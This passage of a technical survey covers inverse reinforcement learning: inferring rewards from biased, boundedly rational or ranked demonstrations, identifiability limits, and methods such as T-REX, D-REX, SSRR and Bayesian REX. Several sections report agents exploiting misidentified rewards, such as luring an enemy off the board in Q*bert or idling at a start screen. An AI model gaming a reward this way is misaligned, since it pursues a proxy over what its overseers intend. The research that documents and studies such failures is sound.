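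Even with a reference demonstration, a progress score contains less information than a reward function in the usual IRL sense. Given one walk to the far café, a progress model can treat arrival there as the goal and estimate how far along the route someone else has got. It has no estimate of what the near café is worth, so it can't be used to advise the walker to switch when roadworks make the far route longer. It also assumes that the demonstration ended where the person wanted to be, so if they walked to the far café by mistake, it still treats arrival there as the goal.

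Progress labels based on elapsed time have another weakness, because they increase even when the robot stands still or drops an object. Some earlier methods, including ReWiND, taught models about setbacks by playing successful recordings backwards, but the reversed recordings can show physically impossible events, such as objects leaping back into a gripper. Wang and colleagues therefore released ReSTEP, a benchmark of 3,156 recordings of real robots, totalling about 15.7 hours. The robots turn parcels over to expose their labels, or scan and store medicine bottles. In 263 recordings, the robot makes a mistake and recovers.

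Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong. The target score rises steadily during a stage, falls during a mistake, and then rises faster so that it still reaches the stage's final value on time. For example, if a stage should take the score from 0.25 to 0.50 in 100 frames, and a mistake lasts from frame 60 to frame 80, the target climbs to 0.40, falls to 0.35 and then climbs to 0.50 at three times the original rate. The size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, so a brief mistake barely lowers the score even if it undoes much of the work.

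Their own model, REMORA, keeps a memory of past images and predicts a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. When several levels seem likely, it picks the one closest to its previous estimate. This prevents it from averaging two plausible stages into a third that is wrong. On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes, the average error was 0.033 with this rule and 0.060 with the median. The rule did not help on the parcel task, where only one of 196 test recordings contained a mistake. SARM (2026), an earlier model that also uses stage labels, had an average error of 0.035 on the bottles. It ordered the moments of each recording slightly better than REMORA, but its estimates were much more jittery.

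REMORA was trained on 1,757 parcel recordings and 1,081 bottle recordings and tested on the same two tasks, so these results are not few-shot. Every recording also ends in success, and the model receives its instruction in words, so it can score well without inferring what the demonstrator wanted.

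## Systematic errors and why behaviour alone cannot fix the reward, from 2015

Most of the methods described so far assume that demonstrators make either random mistakes or none. Random mistakes average out over enough demonstrations, but many human errors are in the same direction every time, like the neighbours' shared overestimate of the far route, and more data doesn't correct them.

### Errors that repeat

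Suppose the route to the far café now passes the near one. The near café is three steps from home and gives a reward of 2. The far one is five steps from home and gives 5. This walker discounts *hyperbolically*, so a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value. At home, the near café is worth 2/4, or 0.5, and the far one 5/6, or 0.83, so the walker sets out for the far café. At the near café's door, the near café is worth 2 and the far one 5/3, or 1.67, so the walker goes in.

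This happens every morning. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and knows that r_N is 2 concludes that r_F is at most 2.47, and a Boltzmann model lowers the estimate further each morning. A constant discount factor can't produce such a reversal, because it gives two rewards that are two steps apart the same relative weight however far away they are.

Different errors can produce the same behaviour. A walker who looks only one step ahead ignores the far café, however much they value it, and so does one who wrongly believes it has closed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model may predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value.

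### Inferring a bias and a preference together

Evans and colleagues put the biases into the behaviour model and infer them along with the reward. Their demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α EU₀(s, a)), where

EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(s′, a′)].

Here U is the reward, d is how far ahead the person is imagining, k is the strength of discounting and α is the reliability parameter written β earlier. The most important factor is how the person imagines their own later choice a′. A *naive* person expects their future self to weigh things as they do now, from a distance of d + 1, while a *sophisticated* person knows that their future self will discount afresh, from a distance of zero.

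In the example, a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain stand on a small grid. Alice takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in, although the other branch was closer to her starting point. Her route suits neither goal, but a naive planner would take it. Beth, a sophisticated planner, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the doughnuts.

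The observer doesn't know what kind of person is walking or which shops they believe are open. The method puts uniform priors on bounded ranges of rewards, beliefs, k and α, and on whether the person discounts and, if so, whether they do so naively. It computes the joint posterior by checking every combination on a grid. Either Alice's choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. If the noodle shop is closed, the posterior includes both the possibility that Beth was avoiding temptation and the possibility that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

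In another test, someone eats doughnuts on two outings and takes a detour to reach the vegetarian café on a third. The method gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A model that does not allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. A group of 120 volunteers, shown evidence that the walker liked the vegetarian café, rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 volunteers, without that evidence, wrote their own explanations. The model's three most likely kinds of explanation matched theirs, and both rankings put false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency, which fits the walks only for a narrow range of rewards. For the three outings, 54 per cent of 50 volunteers (plus or minus 7 points)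 inferred a preference for the café, which is consistent with an even split. These comparisons test whether the method's inferences match people's, not whether either are correct, and Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

### Plans that stop short

A hyperbolic discounter in this model may want the wrong thing at the wrong moment but plans without difficulty. People often plan only part of the way, act, and then plan again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who searches for a plan, stops after exploring a random number of possible states, and follows the partial plan. The search resumes when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

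In one of their mazes, each key opens one door and the goal is one of three gems. Someone who wants the blue gem uses up a key on the nearest door, without realising that the gem requires two other keys, and never reaches it. The method still infers the right goal, because a short search could easily lead someone who wants the blue gem to open that door. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the person moves, it extends only the plans that have run out and gives more weight to those that predicted the move, so it doesn't need a complete plan for every possible goal.

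Eight people judged ten such paths, six of which included a detour or a failure. The method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. Bayesian IRL assumes random action noise, under which people quite often undo their own steps, so it inferred little when someone turned back for a key.

The researchers also tested the method on paths from five human players. Three quarters of the way through each path, it ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem maze and 73 per cent in a game of stacking lettered blocks into words. But in the word game, accuracy on simulated players fell from 87 to 43 per cent when those players judged their distance from the goal much more crudely than assumed in the model.

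These tests had three to 20 possible goals, which the observer knew in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead proposes goals based on what the person has done so far, such as the word "pink" after they put an *i* on top of an *n*. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob et al., 2024) infers how much computation a person uses as well as what they want. Its models matched or beat Boltzmann models on walking routes, human utterances and chess moves, and the inferred budgets correlated with players' skill.

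### Goal inference with unlimited data

These models cover only errors that somebody thought of. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano asks whether more data and computing power would remove that limitation. He imagines an observer who has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who can carry out any calculation on it. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

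We normally judge a model by its accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces everything they do, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine needs information about which actions were mistakes, and the table doesn't contain it. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair."

There may be no well-defined answer. A principled account might well conclude that the human brain optimises reproductive success, which is not the objective we want to learn. Christiano accepts that the approach works for narrow tasks such as driving somewhere, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. It probably can't work for designing a city or running a company.

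### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward R and a *planner* p, their name for a behaviour model, which takes a reward and returns a policy. They assume that the person's policy π is deterministic and that the observer already knows the environment and all of π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

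Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward R, some planner p produces π when given R. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, so p(R) = π for every R. Likewise, for any planner that can produce π, some reward makes it do so. Without an assumption about the planner, the policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

A machine might still hope for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for corrupted reward signals. For any policy π that the machine might follow,

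max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R),

where Reg is the regret. To see why, take the reward R and the policy π′ that give the largest possible regret, M. Under R, the return of π lies somewhere between the best return and that of π′. Under the reversed reward −R, π′ becomes the best policy. The regret of π under R and its regret under −R add up to M, so one of them is at least M/2.

For the original two cafés, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 1.81. A machine that always chooses the far café could incur all of this regret, and one that tosses a coin could incur at most half, 0.905. These are worst cases, so the expected loss may be much smaller for an observer with good reason to think some rewards unlikely.

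Now consider a walker who always goes to the far café. Three very different people would do this:

| Walker | Planner | Reward for setting off to the far café | What a helpful machine would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the far café | picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | far |
| Dislikes it and chooses perversely | picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | near |
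| Is indifferent and follows a habit | goes far whatever the reward | 0 | either |

All other rewards are zero. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs for any policy, which they call *degenerate*, and the table applies them to the cafés. The *greedy* pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. The *anti-greedy* pair flips the signs of both the planner and the reward, and in the *indifferent* pair the planner produces the same policy whatever the reward is. The greedy pair looks sensible for a single walk, but applied to a whole life it implies that a person who keeps losing their keys wants to lose them.

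A sensible explanation also has a perverse counterpart that predicts the same behaviour. A walker who maximises their return with r_N = 1 and r_F = 2 makes the same choice as one who *minimises* their return with r_N = −1 and r_F = −2. If roadworks stretch the far route to ten steps, both switch to the near café, since the far one is then worth 0.70 to the first walker and −0.70 to the second. Observing people in many environments helps with the older ambiguities of IRL, but it can't distinguish these two walkers.

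A planner paired with a reversed reward can still be rational. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker and has a full house, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds those cards. These rewards are opposites, but Alice is rational under both. If Alice were a computer program, we could inspect it to see whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his confidence, provided that its variables represent what their names suggest.

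### Why simplicity does not help

Many impossibility results of this kind go away if one prefers simple hypotheses. A rule that the sun rises every day until next Tuesday fits all past data, but we dismiss it as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, its *Kolmogorov complexity*, and ask whether the true pair is among the simplest. Their argument that it probably isn't goes as follows:

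1. Applying any compatible planner to its reward gives the policy. This takes one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so none of them is much more complex than the policy.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair.
4. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes little code, so any sensible pair has a reversed twin of similar complexity.

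Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than the policy, because it must also specify how far each action departs from what the person wants. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human bias would include the size of each effect. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even in one person from one occasion to another. They call this part of the argument a conjecture. It could be false if the brain contains something like a planner and a reward, because the shortest program for the policy might then run that planner on that reward. The true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and simplicity still could not distinguish it from them.

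The reversed twin is less of a problem than its similar complexity suggests, because a simplicity prior usually halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. If the two sign changes add 20 bits, the twin starts out about a million times less likely. The same halving makes the degenerate pairs a bigger problem, since a sensible pair that needs thousands of extra bits to describe human biases would have almost no prior probability.

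All these lengths depend on the programming language. Someone who already knew the true pair could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for it and every other pair takes a very long program. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages that need little extra code for steps such as flipping a sign or finding the largest number in a list. Their proof relies heavily on this restriction, but ordinary languages satisfy it.

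Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. If the measure includes running time, the indifferent pair is still about as simple as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in other states.

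### Assumptions that restore inference

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs that observation alone can't supply about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Boltzmann rationality is one. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives two others: that people are fully rational, when we infer their preferences from their actions, and that their statements are accurate, when we take their preferences from what they say. The volunteers in the doughnut experiments must have made some assumptions of this kind too.

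A natural reply to the theorem is that modest assumptions are enough to exclude these explanations. Assuming that people choose the better option more often than the worse one rules out the perverse walker. Assuming that they would also change course if their rewards changed enough rules out the indifferent walker. The greedy pair is consistent with both assumptions, so excluding it takes another, such as that people care about where they end up and not about each step as such. Armstrong and Mindermann welcome this line of work and see many possible assumptions between none at all and noisy rationality. The model of Evans and colleagues already falls in this range, since every demonstrator in it is at least trying to earn the reward.

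Such general assumptions don't settle the smoker's case. Even if someone chooses well most of the time, the observer still has to decide whether the daily cigarette is a mistake and the daily coffee isn't. That requires an assumption about those particular choices or a different kind of evidence. The observer might learn the person's biases from tasks whose rewards are known, as Shah and colleagues tried in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), or ask the person to rank outcomes.

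### What economists assume

Economists have long faced a similar problem, because they want to know people's beliefs as well as their preferences. In a world with 10 states and two actions, a policy contains only 10 free numbers, but there are 201 unknowns: 20 for the rewards, 180 for the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, and one for the discount factor. Rawat and Rust (August 2026) survey the assumptions economists make to compensate for the missing information.

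The most common assumption is *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities. A walker who thinks an open café is closed violates it. Under this assumption, economists can estimate the transition probabilities from data and then infer the rewards. As Rawat and Rust point out, methods that learn from recorded transitions without modelling them also make this assumption implicitly.

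If the reward is known instead, behaviour can reveal beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want only to win the game when they serve, which gives a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers thought serve direction affected their chances. They attribute the servers' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs.

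*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that potential shaping leaves the reward undetermined even when the beliefs and the discount factor are known. Economists often resolve this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one *anchor* action in each state. For example, setting r_N to 1 for the walker who went far 7 times in 10 gave r_F = 2.28. If the fixed value is wrong, the model still fits the existing walks perfectly but may mispredict choices on a longer route. Observing the person in two sufficiently different environments can replace the anchor and determine the reward up to an added constant, but only if the behaviour model is right.

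Identifying the discount factor requires separate evidence. Economists look for something that changes a choice's later rewards but not its immediate ones, such as better coffee at the far café. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) shows that each restriction of this kind narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not always to one. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) adds present bias, an extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. The data then usually identify both discounts, but the estimates are imprecise because such restrictions don't capture preference reversals well. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) proves that with a finite horizon, the way choices change over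 time identifies both discounts and the rewards. The last two papers assume that people correctly anticipate their own present bias.

Even knowing a person's bias exactly may not be enough to correct for it. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study an observer who has unlimited data and knows exactly how a person discounts future rewards. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational walker who discounts hyperbolically stands at the door of a near café and can enter now or reach a far café two steps later. If the walker goes to the far café 7 times in 10, then r_F/3 − r_N is 0.85, where r_N and r_F are the rewards of the near and far cafés. This fits both r_N = 1 and r_F = 5.54, and r_N = −1.85 and r_F = −3. Under the second pair, the walker dislikes both cafés and usually chooses the worse one because it comes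 later. For a machine that discounts by a constant factor of 0.9 per step, the far café is best under the first pair and the near one under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that such ambiguity arises in nearly every environment with a limited horizon, unless the person and the machine discount the next step equally.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), cited by Rawat and Rust, showed that some important classes of counterfactual predictions don't require a unique reward, because they are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour. But Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who can't fully optimise, or on telling whether their poor choices come from limited planning or mistaken beliefs.

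## Rankings, failures and doing better than the demonstrator, from 2016

People can often judge an attempt at a task better than they can do the task. Someone who can't hit a topspin shot may still see which of five attempts came closest, and a smoker who wants to quit may say that a day without cigarettes was a better day. These judgements contain information that the behaviour lacks. Using them means assuming that they are mostly accurate. This is a normative assumption too, but it is often easier to accept than the assumption that people act well.

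Judgements also let researchers look for a reward function that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Under such a reward, an attempt that nobody has made may be better still. Most earlier methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations seem as good as possible, and a maximum entropy policy gets only as much reward as the demonstrator did.

### Labelled failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, used the simplest kind of judgement, a label of success or failure for each demonstration. Their method extends maximum causal entropy IRL. The policy must still match the feature averages of the successes, but the objective adds a bonus for differing from those of the failures. The reward for each feature is the sum of two weights. One comes from the successes, by the usual gradient steps, and the other comes from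 the failures:

w_F = (policy's average − failures' average) / λ.

Suppose the failed runs contain 0.8 collisions on average and the current policy, starting from the same places, causes 0.3. With λ = 1, the failures contribute −0.5 to the reward for a collision. If the failed runs resemble the successful ones in another feature, such as reaching the target, a policy that imitates the successes will resemble both, and the failures will contribute little to the reward for that feature. The designer therefore doesn't need to specify what was wrong with a failed run. A small λ gives the failures more influence but can make learning oscillate, so the method starts with a large λ and gradually lowers it.

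In one simulation, a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. With demonstrations from five starting positions, ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while the new method learned a low reward there. The new method kept its advantage when the successful demonstrations covered 2,000 starting positions and the failed ones still covered only five.

Shiarlis and colleagues also recorded 47 demonstrations of an expert steering a real telepresence robot considerately around people. They produced 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing next to them, which is safe and doesn't take an expert. The true reward was unknown, so they fitted one reward to each set by ordinary IRL and used these two rewards to generate the demonstrations for the test. Their method again did better than ordinary IRL, but the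 test data fitted the method's assumptions about behaviour.

The policy still has to match the successes, so it can't use the failures to surpass a mediocre demonstrator. The failures do make the reward less ambiguous, which helps in new situations.

### Ranked demonstrations

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced, drops the matching requirement. Its input is a list of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and R(τ) is the sum of these rewards along trajectory τ. The model gives the probability that trajectory j is better than trajectory i as

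exp(R(τ_j)) / (exp(R(τ_i)) + exp(R(τ_j))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which has the same form as a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options. Training minimises the *pairwise preference loss*, the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over all ranked pairs.

Suppose the walker carries a coffee home, spills 30 ml on Monday and 10 ml on Tuesday, and says that Tuesday's walk was better. A method that matched the average of the two walks would spill 20 ml. Let the reward be −w for each millilitre spilled. With w = 0.1, the returns are −3 and −1, and the model gives Tuesday's walk a probability of e⁻¹/(e⁻³ + e⁻¹), or 0.88, of being the better one. With w = 0 the probability is 0.5, and with w = −0.1 it is 0.12. The losses are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 respectively, so training makes w positive. A walk without spills then has the highest return, although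 the walker has never demonstrated one. Larger values of w reduce the loss further, so a consistent ranking shows which walk is better but not by how much.

The zero reward, which makes any behaviour optimal, no longer fits. Inference also needs neither actions nor a simulator, because the network uses only states and the denominator covers only two recorded trajectories, whereas maximum entropy IRL has to estimate a normalising constant over every possible trajectory. Training a policy on the learned reward still takes trial runs, which in these experiments meant 50 million frames of play for each Atari game.

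Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on video images. T-REX therefore cuts thousands of snippets, typically 50 to 100 observations long, from the recordings and labels each pair of snippets according to the ranks of the full demonstrations. Some labels are wrong, because a good demonstration can contain a bad stretch. For the Atari games, the snippet from the better demonstration never starts earlier than the one from the worse demonstration, which favours rewards that rise as a game progresses.

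Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from reinforcement learning agents saved at intervals during training, and ranked the demonstrations by their true returns. T-REX learned a reward from the nine worst HalfCheetah runs, and the resulting policy covered a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best of those runs. When it learned from the 24 worst runs, the best of which covered 89.9, its policy covered 143.4, while training on the true reward gave 199.1. On the hopping robot, the best demonstration covered 3.7 and the T-REX policy covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 from the true reward. T-REX failed on the ant, where its policy covered 7.3 and the best of the 40 demonstrations covered 54.6. The policies also received a standard penalty for effort, which did not produce forward motion by itself.

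For the Atari games, the researchers hid the score and number of lives from the network. They repeated the experiment with rankings from online workers, taking the majority vote of six workers on each pair.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Pairs the workers got right | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
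| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. Each score is the best of three training runs. GAIL, trained on ten demonstrations comparable to the best of the twelve, beat the average demonstration only on Space Invaders. In a separate test on the hopping robot, T-REX tolerated up to about 15 per cent of pairs being wrongly ordered.

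The huge scores on Q*bert are weak evidence that T-REX inferred the right goal. The learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game, and the policy earned its points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a repeatable trick that appeared in no demonstration. T-REX also did poorly on games that involve mazes and several objectives. With demonstrations from novice human players, again ranked by true score, it outscored the best novice in three of five games but scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had 2,600 points.

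Ranking demonstrations by true return requires knowing the true reward. One experiment instead ranked each robot's runs by date, assuming that a learner improves with practice, and the results were about as good in most cases. That assumption is reasonable for an agent in training, but a person may give in to doughnuts every week for years without improving.

### Making a ranking out of noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for anyone to rank anything. Their method, D-REX, assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that random actions make matters worse. It works as follows:

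1. Clone the demonstrator's policy from the recordings.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels ε. At each step it takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and train a policy on it.

If the spills increase with the noise, the inferred reward for spilling is negative. If an event such as passing the postbox happens equally often at every noise level, its inferred reward should be close to zero.

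D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight tasks out of nine. On HalfCheetah it scored 973 from a single demonstration worth 188. On the hopping robot it scored 2,072, against 1,168 for the best demonstration, but GAIL did better with 2,700. These too are the best of three training runs. The researchers also trained agents on a trivial reward of 1 point for every time step survived:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | 1 point per time step |
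|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

An agent trained on the trivial reward, which uses no information about the demonstrator, beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games. Beating a weak player at a game that rewards survival is therefore a poor test. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because an agent can survive indefinitely in them by doing nothing.

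### A condition for surpassing the demonstrator

The D-REX paper also contains a theorem about when a machine is sure to do better than its teacher. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add to at most 1. The machine outperforms the demonstrations if

(best possible return) − (demonstrator's return) > ε_Φ + 2ε_R / (1 − γ).

Here ε_R is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference in any feature's discounted total between the machine's policy and the best policy. The guarantee applies only if the demonstrator is bad enough and the learned reward is accurate enough. With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 contributes 0.2 to the right-hand side. The walker from the first section had a regret of 0.19, so with this error it is slightly too good for the guarantee to apply, even if ε_Φ is zero.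 The machine may still do better than this walker, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Checking the condition requires the true reward, so it is more useful for explaining successes than for predicting them.

Rankings reduce the reward error. Someone who always goes to the far café doesn't reveal whether they prefer the near one to staying at home, which matters if the far one closes. A ranking of all three options does. With a linear reward, each ranked pair excludes all the weights on one side of a plane, and Kim and colleagues note that comparisons can narrow their sets of candidate rewards in the same way. If the pairs are random, each one removes about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so seven pairs remove 99 per cent. But pairs made from noisy copies of a single policy are not random, and many of them may exclude the same candidates.

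### Performance against noise

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) showed in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that, with three runs at different noise levels, the pairwise loss is lowest when the middle run's return is exactly halfway between the other two. This holds whether the noise levels are 0, 50 and 100 per cent or 0, 1 and 100 per cent, even though 1 per cent of noise usually does little harm.

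Chen and colleagues measured how performance declined with noise in ten Atari and robot tasks and found that an S-shaped curve fitted well:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the noise level and the other four numbers set the curve's height, steepness and position. On average it explained 99.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 81.2 per cent under D-REX's assumption. Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), first runs AIRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with the rough reward, and fits the curve to the scores. Then it trains a new reward so that each run's total comes as close as possible to the curve's value at that run's noise level. Because AIRL's reward is reliable only near the policy it was trained with, they also developed a version, Noisy-AIRL, that adds noise during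 training.

| Task | Correlation with true returns, SSRR | Correlation with true returns, D-REX | Average demonstration | SSRR policy | D-REX policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
| Hopping robot | 0.94 | −0.02 | 1,130 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 0.97 | 0.62 | 1,157 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

Part of the improvement came from better data. When D-REX learned from Noisy-AIRL's runs instead of a clone's, the correlation between its learned reward and the true one rose to 0.88 on the hopping robot but fell to 0.20 on the ant. For both methods, the researchers chose whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which is impossible outside a simulation. They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. Its successful shots were 32 per cent faster than the demonstrated ones and had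 more spin. To achieve its accuracy, SSRR needs many trial runs during inference, whereas T-REX needs none.

A more basic objection to D-REX is that noise may not lower performance. The proof supporting D-REX assumes that each state has one best action and doesn't account for how one mistake leads to another. In most of the Atari games, clones without noise often got stuck, for instance by never launching a new ball in Breakout, so the researchers set the lowest noise level at 2 per cent. If a clone performs worse than random actions, as cloning did on HalfCheetah in the GAIL experiments, adding noise improves it, so the ranking is backwards.

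Systematic errors can have the same effect. One example is the walker who sets out for the far café, worth 5, but always gives in at the door of the near one, worth 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the far café is still worth 4.05 from that door. A clone that always goes in earns 2, while one that picks at random earns 3.03 on average. D-REX ranks the first clone higher and so infers a lower reward for the far café. SSRR would probably make the same mistake, because it scores the noisy runs with a reward learned from the same walks.

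### Features that accompany success

A correct ranking can also lead to the wrong reward. Suppose Monday's walk, with the large spill, took 10 minutes and Tuesday's took 12. A reward of 1 per minute, with nothing for the coffee, gives returns of 10 and 12 and predicts the ranking with the same probability of 0.88 as before. But a machine that maximised this reward would prolong the walk indefinitely.

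Better players tend to survive longer, so the same confusion arises in games. On Pong, T-REX learned to prefer long games without a clear winner. D-REX's agents sometimes stayed at the start screen, collecting a tiny reward for every moment there. Brown and colleagues added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. This solved the problem, but it relies on someone knowing that doing nothing is bad, so D-REX still needs some human judgement.

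Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Irrelevant features that vary with the preferences, errors in the preferences and missing information about the state can all make it worse. Optimising a wrong reward also leads the policy into situations that differ from the training data and have a high learned reward but a low true reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this to CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. More comparisons may not remove every error, since a 2026 theorem shows that ranking estimators can stay wrong by a constant.

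One response is to keep many rewards that fit the ranking and check whether a policy scores similarly under them. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, do this with Bayesian REX, which uses the pairwise probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The method first trains a network to turn each image into 64 features, then freezes the network and models the reward as a weighted sum of those features. It computes each demonstration's feature totals once, and testing new weights then takes a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, a laptop drew 100,000 sets of weights from the posterior in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours of training for a single set.

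Policies trained on the posterior mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested, and beat T-REX's scores in three. On small grid worlds, Bayesian REX always did better than Bayesian IRL when both learned from ranked, suboptimal demonstrations. With more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking, Bayesian IRL was clearly better.

To evaluate a policy, Bayesian REX computes its return under every sampled reward function and takes the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. On Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing for nearly 100,000 steps had the highest mean predicted return, 102.5, but its 5th percentile was −1,557. The best ordinary policy had a mean of 57.6 and a 5th percentile of 31.5, so it ranked above the idle policy on the cautious estimate.

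On Breakout it was less helpful. The cautious estimate, the 5th percentile, was 1.0 for the idle policy, which scored zero, but −370 for a policy that scored 401 points, probably because the second policy broke high rows of bricks that no demonstration had reached. The highest estimate, 6.2, was for an ordinary policy that scored only 41. The researchers then ranked one run of the 401-point policy above all the demonstrations and one idle run below them, and the estimates changed to 289 and −13.5. Correcting the order took only these two extra comparisons, but it required someone to watch both policies play first.

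### Ties and unknown skill

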